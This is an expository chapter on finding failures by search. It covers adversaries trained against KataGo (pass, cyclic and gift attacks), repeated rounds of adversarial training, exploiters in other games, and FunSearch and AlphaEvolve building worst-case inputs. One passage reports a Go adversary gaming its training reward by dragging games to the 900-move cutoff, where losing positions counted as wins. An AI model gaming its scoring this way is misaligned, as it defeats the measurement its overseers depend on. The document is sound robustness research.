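Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo by hand so that it does not pass until its only legal moves are inside territory that it cannot lose. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against this version, so its true win rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits.

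The patch also introduced a fault. In a seki, opposing groups share a few empty points and whoever plays there first loses stones, so neither player should. A program that isn't allowed to pass may have to play there. In a separate run, Wang and colleagues started an adversary from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, and it learned to set up such positions repeatedly. It lost to the unpatched KataGo, so its wins were evidence of a fault in the patch rather than in the original program.

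### The cyclic attack

Repeating the attack on the patched program, again starting from random weights, produced a different adversary. Its curriculum had 28 stages. In the first 11 it played old and new networks that did not search, and in the rest it played the newest network, with visits rising from 2 to 131,072. Training took 2,223 V100 days, or 14% of KataGo's estimated compute. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% of the number in KataGo's training, but games against a victim that searches deeply take a lot of compute.

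The table gives its results against KataGo's newest network. The adversary itself used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

If the adversary plays Black and White equally often, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a win rate of p means that exploitability is at least 2p − 1. The maximum exploitability is 1. The result against the original at 4,096 visits gives a bound of about 0.95, and the result at 10 million visits gives 0.44. The second bound is less certain, because 36 wins in 50 games are compatible with a true win rate of roughly 58% to 83%. Even 58% would be remarkable, because KataGo needs more than an hour per move to make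 10 million visits on good consumer hardware.

The bound also depends on when training stops. After 750 V100 days, the adversary won 64.6% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. After 1,206 days it won 94%, and the final thousand days added less than two points. Stopping at 750 days, a third of the total, would have given a lower bound on exploitability of 0.29 instead of 0.91.

*Game analysis*, a page on the attack's website, describes a typical game, with commentary by Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team. The adversary opened badly, and by move 9 KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90%. From move 20 the adversary built a small group of stones that looked dead. It began to use them at move 74, and over more than 100 moves it surrounded a group of KataGo's stones that formed a closed loop. Until move 189, KataGo could have rescued the group with a simple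 move, and Pelrine thinks that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found one. After move 189 the group was lost, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that networks like this one have trouble judging groups that form a loop, which are rare in normal games. KataGo's estimates in another of the games fit that idea. They fell from 91% to under 1% between moves 248 and 250, then were above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and below 1% again at move 272, just before the adversary captured the group.

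More search lowered the adversary's win rate against KataGo from 97% to 72% but did not remove the fault. The same page lists positions from five games in which KataGo still failed to find the right move with a billion visits. Tree search corrects a network's mistakes by looking ahead to positions that the network judges correctly. If the network misjudges the loop until just before the capture, the search may have to look very far ahead.

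Nobody is known to have exploited this fault before, although KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it. Wang and colleagues also wrote several simple attacks by hand. One won almost half its games as White against the unpatched KataGo, but none worked well against the patched version.

### Why losing to amateurs matters

The adversary is not simply a better Go program than KataGo, since it lost to Tony Wang, a novice player and one of the researchers. *Human games*, another page on the website, records that he beat the cyclic adversary by 65.5 and 36.5 points, and the pass adversary by more than 250 points in both of their games.

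The adversary beats KataGo, which beats top professionals, who beat novices, yet novices beat the adversary. This would be impossible if playing strength were a single scale. Game theorists call such a loop non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. The simplest explanation is that the adversary's wins depend on something specific to KataGo.

Tony Wang played only two games against each adversary, and the adversary was at a disadvantage because its search modelled him as KataGo. *Human games* notes this, but predicts that the adversary would have lost even with an accurate model of him. The researchers later let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server, and other novices beat it too.

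In the games shown on the page *Cyclic attack*, the adversary lost to KataGo four times, by between 127.5 and 282.5 points on a board of 361 intersections. It lost by so much because it has a single plan and almost no alternative when that plan fails. An opponent that played well in general would lose some close games.

Non-transitivity also complicates ratings. Wang and colleagues placed KataGo on the human scale by starting with ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and adding up the rating differences between programs. This method assumes that strength is transitive, which is probably good enough for ordinary games, and KataGo's superhuman strength at 4,096 visits isn't in serious doubt. But no such rating could have predicted its results against the adversary.

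### Other Go programs and a human attacker

The researchers also tested the cyclic adversary against two other Go programs without further training. According to the page *Transfer*, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so the opponents repeatedly made moves it had not planned for. These rates are low, but a program that loses to novices would normally win no games against either opponent.

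It is less clear that these wins used the same trick. The page shows two wins against Leela Zero, by 354.5 points after 625 moves and by 367.5 points after 778 moves. To win by that much, the adversary must have owned every point on the board at the end. Typical wins over KataGo were by around 120 points in about 350 moves. A long collapse by Leela Zero may therefore have contributed as much as a looped group.

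Games played by a human gave better evidence that Go programs share the weakness. Kellin Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then played the cyclic attack himself, without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on KGS, a version of KataGo that had no connection with the team. In the game he lost, he captured the looped group, but the bot still had enough points to win. He also beat the bot after giving it nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a top human player would almost never lose. He won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits.

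Pelrine did so much better than the adversary against an unfamiliar program because he understood the attack and could adapt to the program's replies, while the adversary had learned a way of playing that depended on how KataGo in particular plays. Other people have since used the attack on FineArt, Sai and ELF OpenGo. So the search's most useful product was a description of the fault that a person could apply. No single winning game would have provided that description, and it took an expert to see what the games had in common.

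### AlphaZero and other trained opponents

Around the same time, Timbers and colleagues attacked a copy of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo adapted. Their adversary also used the victim's own network to choose the victim's replies during search, and its training curriculum increased the victim's visits. According to Wang and colleagues, it won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits.

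These give bounds on exploitability of 0.8 and 0.3, lower than the bounds for KataGo, but they don't show that AlphaZero is more robust, because the victims, training budgets and curricula all differed. The strength of the AlphaZero copy is also uncertain, because it has never played KataGo or any human. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 800 visits it plays at least as well as a top-200 professional and may be superhuman.

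Timbers and colleagues also designed their method for games with hidden information. In poker, the search cannot work out the victim's reply from the current position, because the reply depends on cards the adversary can't see. Before each simulation, the search therefore deals the victim an imaginary hand, weighted by how likely the victim would have been to play as it has with that hand. For example, if the victim has raised, and it raises far more often with strong cards, the search deals it strong cards more often. This calculation uses Bayes' rule and needs the victim's action probabilities for every possible hand. Using an approximate copy of the victim makes the adversary weaker, but whatever the adversary wins against the real victim is still a lower bound on what the best possible adversary could win.

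*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of test to compare training methods for a different two-player game. It holds each finished agent fixed, trains an exploiter against it until the exploiter stops improving, and reports the exploiter's success rate. An agent that had trained alone was easier to exploit than almost all the agents trained by two-player methods, including two methods that use a growing pool of opponents. The rates can be compared because every agent faced the same kind of exploiter, but each is only a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is, since an exploiter can stop improving before it finds the best strategy.

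A plain adversary, which is rewarded when the victim fails, is useless in cooperative games because it can refuse to help, and then even a perfect partner scores badly. Gleave and colleagues kept to competitive games for a related reason. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) includes an example from a game where two agents collect coins together. A plain adversary collected none and every victim scored zero, so the scores gave no information about the victims.

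The same work then requires the adversary to be rational, meaning its behaviour must be the best response to some possible partner, which rules out pure sabotage. One victim trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the rational adversary. It had learned to expect that the two agents would always move around each other clockwise. That is a real weakness, because a sensible partner might well go the other way.

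Poker agents that learn to exploit weak opponents resemble trained adversaries but have a different purpose. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts its play based on earlier hands against an opponent, while staying competitive with near-optimal strategies. It has to handle many opponents, so it cannot specialize in the rare mistakes of one strong program.

### What the method needs and what it misses

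To train an adversary, an attacker needs a copy of the victim that runs quickly. Playing a million ten-minute games one at a time on a public server would take about 19 years. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train a network to imitate a victim that is slow or inaccessible, but they expect this to take an enormous number of observed moves in a game like Go. For a victim that searches deeply, they propose copying its network and training the copy further to predict the victim's moves, but this requires the victim's weights.

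The method also needs a way for the adversary to get its first win. KataGo's published training history made this easy, but many systems have no published history. Lowering the victim's search budget can provide some easier stages, but for a victim that doesn't search, they can come only from its training history.

Another limit is the time it takes to train an adversary. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts these attacks with MADRID, which works with any kind of agent and is faster because it trains no adversary. The speed advantage applies to the search itself, but most of MADRID's reference teams came from TiZero's own long training. A trained adversary tests whether an opponent can force a loss from the opening position, while MADRID tests whether the victim plays well from any position.

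A trained adversary is rewarded only for winning, so the reward does not encourage it to find a second way to win. The unpatched KataGo already had the cyclic weakness when the first adversary trained against it, but that adversary won 99.9% of its games by passing. Training found the cyclic attack only after a patch stopped the pass attack from working. KataGo's developers later trained it on cyclic positions as well, and further training restored part of the adversary's success.

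This method also misses mistakes that don't change the winner. KataGo could misjudge a corner in every game and still win by 20 points, and the adversary would get the same reward as if KataGo had played perfectly. By contrast, the chess test against tablebases in an earlier section caught every move that gave away a win or a draw in the endgames it covered, whether or not an opponent could have steered a game to that position.

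## Searching again after a repair

Repairing a system changes it, so earlier search results may not apply to the repaired version. For example, the patch that stopped the pass attack on KataGo did not stop the cyclic attack, and it introduced a new fault in positions where neither player should move.

The quickest check is to rerun the inputs that prompted the repair, which software developers call regression testing. It shows whether the patch works on those inputs but gives little evidence about the fault behind them. If the developer of the faulty adder stores the correct answers to 1,000 questions that it got wrong, those questions will pass, but the adder will still fail on 4,499,000 others. A new random search would need about 222,000 questions to find one of them. A search that starts from a repaired failure is much faster. Eight of the 108 possible single-digit changes to 999,999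 + 1 give another failing question, such as 999,999 + 2, so the search needs about 14 tries unless the developer stored those questions too.

A trained adversary is harder to reuse, because its network has learned how the old victim replies. It may lose every game to the repaired victim even when a small change of strategy would win. Testing the repair therefore requires training an adversary against the repaired victim. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack.

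### Where the new search starts

The quickest option is to fine-tune the old adversary, which means continuing to train it. The old adversary already beats a victim very similar to the new one, so fine-tuning is a good test of whether the patch removed the weakness or only one version of it. But it will probably find another version of the same attack.

To look for different failures, the searcher can resume training from a checkpoint, a saved earlier copy of the adversary. Tseng and colleagues used one from the run that produced the cyclic adversary, saved after 164 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100). It was the first checkpoint that could beat KataGo without search, but it had not yet learned the cyclic attack, so further training could take it in another direction. They also tried starting from a strong player, a copy of the KataGo network under attack, but the adversary's win rate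 stayed flat for 50 million training steps.

Either way, training again follows a curriculum in which the victim's visits increase from a very low number. Once the victim used several hundred visits, the researchers often required a win rate of 90% instead of 75% before moving on, because games against deeper search take much more computing. The victim must also play the same way in training as in the final test. In one run the adversary's win rate was about 14 percentage points higher in training than in testing, and the researchers had to make the victim's settings match.

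### KataGo's first repair

In December 2022, David Wu added cyclic positions to KataGo's training, so that 0.08% of its self-play games started from a position in which the cyclic attack was under way. He picked the positions by hand from the adversary's games and added contrasting examples, such as the same group with more or fewer free points next to it. This was a mild form of adversarial training, which means training a system on inputs that made it fail. Wu kept it mild so that KataGo would not get worse at ordinary Go.

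The old adversary had won 97% of its games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, but it won none of 50 against a May 2023 network at only 32 visits. Fifty games can't rule out a low win rate. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack's website, the new network won 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against networks that had learned from the cyclic positions. It won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000. KataGo had learned to handle only loops like those it had trained on. The adversary still won by capturing a looped group, but the loop now formed near the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

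The 47% win rate probably understates the weakness, because Wang and colleagues stopped training for a conference deadline while it was still rising. The retrained adversary also got worse against the 2022 network, winning 56% of games instead of 97%. Its skill was evidently specific to one network, so the adversary's earlier losses were a poor guide to whether KataGo could still be beaten.

### The gift attack

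Tseng and colleagues next attacked KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, which had received more than twice as much of this adversarial training. After about 1,700 GPU-days of training from the early checkpoint, they found an attack that does not involve loops. It won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which they consider KataGo superhuman.

The attack relies on the rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo gives the adversary two stones by adding one next to a stone of its own that is already trapped, and the adversary captures both. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but the rule forbids this because it would return the board to its position before the gift. The capture gives the adversary's surrounded group the space it needs to survive. KataGo's network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids, and the gift would gain KataGo nothing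 even without the rule.

*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the site, describes a game in which KataGo estimated by move 24 that it had a 98% chance of winning. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, which did no harm. At move 344 the same offer brought a dead group back to life, and at move 366 it happened again on the other side of the board and decided the game.

After the researchers reported the attack, Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged these positions, so the weakness was probably already there when the earlier searches missed it. But the gift adversary did poorly when the victim searched more deeply. The Go expert Kellin Pelrine reproduced the attack by hand against KataGo without search, but failed when it used 256 and 512 visits.

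The adversary also learned to exploit a flaw in its own oracle. To save time, the researchers stopped training games after 900 moves and scored the board as it stood, so a position that would lose if played out could count as a win. The adversary began to drag games out to the limit with fights over repeated captures. This happened in 59% of training games. Scoring such games as losses cut the share to 22%, and penalizing them more heavily than the worst possible ordinary loss cut it to zero.

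### Two more cyclic attacks

Tseng and colleagues also continued training the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network, updating its opponent roughly once a week as KataGo released new versions. After 1,098 more GPU-days, the adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built almost the same shape inside the loop every time. The researchers suspect that fewer kinds of loop still worked after KataGo's training.

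In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May the gift adversary's win rate had dropped from 91% to 0% in 200 games, and the cyclic adversary's from 65% to 3%. The new network would almost certainly have passed a regression test.

The researchers then trained the 2023 adversary against the May 2024 network. After only 293 GPU-days, it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. This adversary makes KataGo build an unusually large loop.

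The later adversary also did better against the older December 2023 network than the adversary trained for that network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits instead of 27%. The earlier adversary had almost four times as much additional training, but its win rate still understated how weak the network was. Tseng and colleagues guess that the earlier adversary's long curriculum slowed it down and that it happened to settle on a narrow shape that was hard to improve.

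Pelrine's experience was similar. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat KataGo at 512 visits with the narrow version of the attack. He beat it at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with the large loop.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

KataGo's repairs used a small number of positions that people had picked. Tseng and colleagues also tried iterated adversarial training, a more thorough method that needs no Go expertise. They ran nine rounds, starting with the 2022 KataGo network as the victim and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they first trained the victim, which played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the other 82% against itself to preserve its general strength. They then froze the victim and trained the adversary against it.

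| Round | GPU-days training the victim | GPU-days training the adversary | Most visits the victim used while the adversary trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Repairing the nine victims took 282 GPU-days in total, and training the adversaries took 18 times as many. Each victim soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it trained on, and it usually beat all the earlier adversaries too.

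But each repair worked only until the next adversary was trained. The final adversary won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it and all its predecessors took 26% as much compute as training the victim. The victim had also become somewhat weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the original 2022 network at 4,096 visits.

All nine adversaries used loops, but the loops differed in size, position and which of the adversary's own stones were inside. The second adversary built a very large group inside its loop, and the last built a diamond of four stones. A person who knows how to beat one version would almost certainly know how to beat the others, but the victims had to learn each one separately.

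### Adversaries that got stuck

In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the adversary did poorly against any victim that used 16 or more visits. If the experiment had ended after one of those rounds, the victim would have looked robust, because it had beaten every previous adversary and a new one trained against it had mostly failed.

Those victims were not robust, because the final adversary beat all nine even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the three weak adversaries may have got stuck refining a mediocre strategy they found early. Training rewards small improvements to whatever already works a little, and the first steps towards a better strategy would win fewer games.

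The researchers couldn't rule out that successful attacks on the victims in those rounds take longer to find. They also gave the adversaries in rounds 6 and 8 relatively short training runs, which may explain part of the failure. This explanation is weaker for round 5, where the adversary trained for 862 GPU-days and reached only 32 visits.

A badly chosen curriculum can have the same effect. In round 4, the researchers switched the adversary from a half-trained version of the victim to the finished one, playing at 64 visits, and it won about 3% of games with no sign of improvement. More training against the half-trained version raised this only to 5%. When they started again with the finished victim at 4 visits, the adversary began to improve. They estimate that skipping the half-trained version would have saved 420 GPU-days.

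A search that starts without any knowledge of the earlier rounds can also miss weaknesses that remain after a repair. Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against the final victim, one from the early checkpoint and one from the original cyclic adversary. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, these adversaries won 81% and 91.5% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096, and neither improved much with further training. The adversary from the nine rounds won 59% at 4,096 visits, where the other two results alone would have suggested that the victim was nearly safe.

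The original cyclic adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The researchers therefore could not tell from a flat training curve alone whether an adversary had reached its limit or was about to improve.

The researchers looked for a rule to predict which adversaries succeed against deep search. The successful ones had generally started from an adversary that already beat a strong victim, and most had trained against a gradual sequence of victims. But the adversary with the large loop succeeded without a gradual sequence, and one of the two late adversaries failed despite starting from an adversary that already beat a strong victim. Luck in training probably matters too. The best protection against bad luck is to run several searches from different starting points and judge the victim by the strongest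 adversary, not the average one.

### A different kind of network

The other Go programs that lose to cyclic attacks, such as Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, probably all use a convolutional network, as KataGo does. Each layer of such a network combines information from nearby points on the board. Wu suggested that the network learns a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large groups. If so, changing the network's design might be a better repair than adding training positions.

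To test this, Tseng and colleagues built a Go engine on a vision transformer, a network in which every part of the board can exchange information with every other part in a single layer. They trained it only on games against itself, so it could not copy the habits of a convolutional network. They estimate that it plays about as well as the strongest professionals at 32,768 visits. *Vision transformer* reports that it won two of three games against professionals at 65,536 visits. It lost the other after a mistake in a complicated corner opening. KataGo's developer had repaired this weakness in KataGo with handmade training positions, which the new engine had not trained on.

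Without further training, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against the repaired engine at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of fine-tuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the engine by hand at that setting.

This is good evidence that convolution is not necessary for the weakness. It is weaker evidence about how much compute an attack needs, because the engine had only 563 GPU-days of training and the adversary's total was more than four times that. A much deeper transformer might still do better. Tseng and colleagues cite another team's network that combines convolutional and transformer designs. It handled a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but it was still vulnerable.

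Their main remaining possible explanation is self-play. An engine that plays only against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side learns to punish a badly judged loop. This fits the results, but they did not test it by training a strong engine any other way.

### What the repairs achieved

Tseng and colleagues conclude that their defences make attacks harder but not impossible. Their figures and those from the first repair show how far each claim holds. The table's second column counts only the training added for each victim, and the third counts all the adversary's training since its random start.

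| Victim | Added adversary training (GPU-days) | Adversary's total compute as a share of the victim's | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with deeper search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 2,223 | 10% | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 1,155 | 13% | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 1,098 | 13% | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 293 | 9% | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
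| Victim after nine rounds | 1,005 | 26% | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |

(Wang and colleagues put the share for the 2022 network at 14%. Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.)

An attacker now needs more total training than in 2022 and wins less often. The old attacks mostly stopped working, and the two adversaries that started without the benefit of the nine rounds failed against deep search. *Beyond the Board*, a summary published by the research institute FAR.AI, describes the attacks on the December 2023 network as harder to carry out.

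The compute needed for a successful attack did not rise steadily, though. An attacker who already had the 2023 adversary needed only 293 GPU-days to beat the May 2024 network, about a quarter of what the previous attack had taken, and won more often. There were too few training runs, and too much luck in each, to establish a trend in either direction.

KataGo resisted the known attacks after each repair, but none of the repairs removed the cyclic weakness, its inability to judge looped groups. Every victim in the table lost to a loop attack, and in the typical one a novice could have saved the game by first capturing the adversary's stones inside the loop.

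Because defending against a known attack takes so little compute, Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The difficulty is producing the attacks, which took most of the compute in the nine rounds. They suggest finding attacks faster, using training methods that generalize from fewer examples, and training against a varied group of opponents.

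### KataGo networks since 2025

KataGo has changed considerably since these experiments. In April 2026, its training project announced a new large network, which it began using for self-play. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official release to support transformer models. The project describes these as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. It planned to switch its self-play to them as well.

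Nobody appears to have published an adversary trained against these new networks, so it is not known whether they still have the weakness. The win rates above don't apply to them. Their greater strength is no evidence of a repair, since the 2022 network was already far stronger than any human when it lost to the cyclic attack. The vision-transformer experiment also gives little reason to expect a change of design alone to solve the problem.

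## Language models that write programs to generate hard inputs

Most of the searches described so far return individual inputs, and someone still has to work out what the failures have in common. It took an expert to see the pattern in the adversary's wins over KataGo. A search over generator programs, which are short programs that each output a test input, can return the pattern itself, because the search edits the program and tests the victim on its output.

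For the faulty adder, such a program might take a number of digits n and return the pair 10ⁿ − 1 and 1. With n = 6 it gives 999,999 + 1, and for every n the sum has the longest possible carry for an adder of that width. Language models made this kind of search practical because the programs they rewrite usually still work, unlike most randomly edited ones.

### The FunSearch loop

Much of this work follows FunSearch, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in *Nature*. It works like this:

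1. The searcher writes a scoring function and a simple first program, and stores the program in a database with its score.
2. The system draws a program from the database, favouring those with high scores.
3. A language model receives the program's code and a request for a similar program that would score better.
4. The system runs the new program. If it crashes, the system discards it. Otherwise it scores the output and adds the program to the database.
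5. The loop returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

This approach uses the evolutionary loop from earlier, with a language model making the mutations. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi, Rouhana et al., 2025) describes how FunSearch avoids getting stuck on one idea. It evolves several clusters of programs separately, periodically deletes the half whose best programs score lowest, and starts replacements from the best programs of the surviving clusters.

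The language model doesn't have to be very good, because only the best program it writes counts. In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models on one problem. The larger model, gpt-4.1-mini, wrote better programs on average, but the smaller gpt-4.1-nano wrote the best one, by a small margin. Making the model's choices more random also helped.

### Which inputs have short programs

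AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies it to mathematical problems and explains why searching over programs can work better than searching over the objects directly. Many optimal objects have a short description as code, and many different programs produce the same object, which makes it easier to find. The many mediocre objects that trap an ordinary search may not correspond to any simple program. A program can also take a size as its input, so a pattern found on small cases carries over to large ones.

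Asking a language model for a new program takes far longer than changing one number in a list, so the search may try thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates.

Generator programs will probably miss irregular inputs. The faulty adder gets 483,729 + 516,275 wrong, but the shortest description of that question is more or less its own digits. If a victim failed only on a few unrelated questions like this one, a generator program could only list them, and the language model would become a slow way of changing numbers. Nikoleit's team saw something similar when their first program was a plain list of numbers. The rewrites mostly changed the numbers and rarely added loops or formulas. A first program with a loop started with a low score and ended with a higher one. Starting from the best example already known gave a high score at once, but the search soon stalled.

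### Four heuristics and their worst cases

A heuristic is a fast method that does not guarantee the best answer. Nikoleit and colleagues looked for inputs on which four standard heuristics, or types of solution, do badly. For most of them, they scored each input by dividing the value of the heuristic's solution by the lowest possible value, which an exact solver can compute for small inputs. A score of 1.5 disproves any claim that the heuristic is always within 40% of the best.

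They compared FunSearch with a plain local search, which starts from random numbers, adds random noise and keeps the changes that improve the input. They also edited FunSearch's programs by hand, removing whatever made no difference to the score, and then tried to prove something about the result.

| Problem | Best known before | Local search | FunSearch | FunSearch with human editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
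| Knapsack | 2.0 | 1.93 | 646.92 | Grows faster than any polynomial |
| Bin packing | 1.3 | 1.478 | 1.497 | 1.5 |
| k-median clustering | 1.0 | 1.36 | 1.538 | 1.618 |
| Gasoline | 2.0 | 2.11 | 3.05 | 4.65 |

The figures for local search and FunSearch are the best of 30 trials, so they don't show how well a single run usually does.

**Bin packing.** Items arrive one by one and must go into bins of size 1. The Best-Fit heuristic puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room. The searcher chooses the item sizes, but the items arrive in random order. The score is an average over 10,000 shuffles.

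FunSearch's program began with items of size 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, which fill two bins. It then split the 0.8 into seven items of 0.114 and the 0.4 into five items of 0.08. The fourteen items still fit into two bins, but Best-Fit almost always needs three, which gave a score of 1.4978.

The human editors noticed the repetition, dropped the items of 0.2 and 0.6, and kept only two groups: a items of size 1/a and b items of size 1/b. For example, with six items of 1/6 and seven of 1/7, each group fills a bin exactly and no mixture does, so Best-Fit needs a third bin if it ever mixes them. Best-Fit always puts the first six items in the first bin, so it can avoid a third bin only if those six are all the same size, which happens in 8 of the 1,716 possible orders. The expected score is 1.4977, practically the same as before the edit.

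The edit was useful because the groups can be made larger. With ten items of 1/10 and eleven of 1/11, Best-Fit succeeds in only 12 of 352,716 orders, and the score approaches 1.5 as the groups grow. The editors could prove this, whereas FunSearch had produced one list with a measured score. However, all these examples need only two bins. FunSearch found no interpretable example that improved on the known ones for the separate question of how badly Best-Fit does when the number of bins is large.

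In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a profit. The Nemhauser–Ullmann algorithm adds the items one at a time and keeps a list of the packings that no other packing beats on both weight and profit. Its running time depends on how long this list gets. Researchers didn't know whether an intermediate list could be much longer than the final one, and in the best examples it was about twice as long.

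After some tidying, the FunSearch example had n items with weight 8 and profit 8, then n items with weight 2 and profit 1, then one item with weight 4 and profit 4 and one with weight 2 and profit 2. The items with profit 1 have the least profit per unit of weight, so they are worth packing only to fill a gap that the larger items leave. The last two items fill those gaps better, which shrinks the list from 66,942 packings to 2,559 when n = 9, a factor of 26.

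These counts treat packings with the same total weight and profit as different. An implementation that merges them would have only 46 packings before the last two items and 49 after, so the example would not slow it down. Nikoleit's team fixed this by changing the items slightly so that no two packings on the list tie. They also replaced the equal large items with powers of two and added more items at the end. They proved that the list can shrink by a factor that grows at least as fast as n^((√n − 3)/2), which settles the question. The scoring code had a bug that made it underestimate the length of some lists, but the proof doesn't depend on the score.

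k-median clustering divides points into k groups so that the total distance from the points to their group's central point is as small as possible. A hierarchical clustering goes from k + 1 groups to k by merging two of them, so it cannot always be the best at every k. The question is how much worse than the best it has to be.

FunSearch's program had points in 14 dimensions with weights up to 10¹⁵. The editors kept only three kinds of point: the origin, one point on each negative axis at distance c, and an extremely heavy point at (1, …, 1). With d axes, the heavy point is at distance d from the origin, which is less than c, so the best first merger joins the origin to the heavy point. But the best way to make two groups leaves the heavy point alone and gathers the rest around the origin. Any hierarchy is therefore worse than optimal at one of these two levels. The editors chose c so that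 both mistakes are worse than optimal by the same factor c/d, which approaches the golden ratio (about 1.618) as d grows.

**Gasoline.** The goal of this puzzle is to place fuel canisters around a circular road so that a car can get round with the smallest possible tank. For the multidimensional version, which has several kinds of fuel, earlier work had conjectured that a certain rounding algorithm never needs more than twice the smallest tank. FunSearch started from a known bad case with one kind of fuel and added a second. The only manual edit before generalizing the pattern was to delete the last element of each list. With 124 canisters and three kinds of fuel, the algorithm needs 186 units where 40 would do, a factor of 4.65. Judging by the computed values, the factor seems to tend towards 6 for three kinds of fuel, but nobody has proved this.

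### Were the budgets comparable?

Local search ran for three minutes per trial, while the FunSearch runs that produced the published programs made between 500 and 2,400 requests to a language model. At one second each, 2,400 sequential requests would take 40 minutes. Local search was also limited to inputs of a fixed size (20 items for knapsack, 13 for bin packing, 8 points for clustering and 14 canisters for gasoline). FunSearch's programs could make larger inputs, which allow higher scores on these problems.

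At the same size, the structured examples score close to those found by local search, except in knapsack. In the gasoline problem with 14 canisters and two kinds of fuel, the structured example scores 2.17, against 2.11 for local search. For clustering with 8 points, the edited example is proven to score at least 1.28, while local search found an example that scores 1.36. In bin packing with 13 items, the edited example makes Best-Fit use a third bin in 99.5% of orders, against about 96% for local search. In knapsack with 20 items, the structured example reaches a factor of 26, against 1.93 for local search.

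On three of the four problems, most of FunSearch's lead over local search comes from patterns that can be scaled up. Local search was about as good at finding a bad input of a given size, and in three minutes it beat the previous record on all three. Its score of 2.11 was enough to refute the gasoline conjecture, although its lists of numbers were irregular and had no pattern the researchers could generalize. A fairer test would give local search several hours and let it vary the input size.

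FunSearch also failed on some problems. For one measure of how badly a standard clustering method can do, neither FunSearch nor local search recovered the best known example from a trivial start. When both started from that example, local search improved it slightly more than FunSearch did.

### AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems

AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines, while FunSearch edits a single function of 10 to 20 lines. It also uses stronger language models and needs thousands of requests instead of millions. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, most of which involve finding an object that makes some quantity as large or small as possible.

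They mostly used what they call search mode, which partly removes the bias towards regular inputs. Each program in the database is a search procedure that gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and it is scored by the best object it finds. One slow request to the language model can set off millions of fast trials. In one problem, about how closely a function's convolution with itself can resemble a flat block, this raised the best known value from 0.9016 to 0.961. The winning function has 50,000 steps and no visible pattern. In the alternative, generalizer mode, the program has to build a good object for any size, and its score is an average over many sizes, as with the generator programs above.

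AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems, improved several and did worse on others. For one problem about sets of integers, it could not beat the record until the prompt included code for a classical construction. For a problem about polynomials with coefficients of 1 and −1, its results got worse as the degree rose above 40. In a test on prime numbers, the researchers hid what the problem was, and the search reached 0.938, while mathematicians had reached 0.9926 by the same kind of argument.

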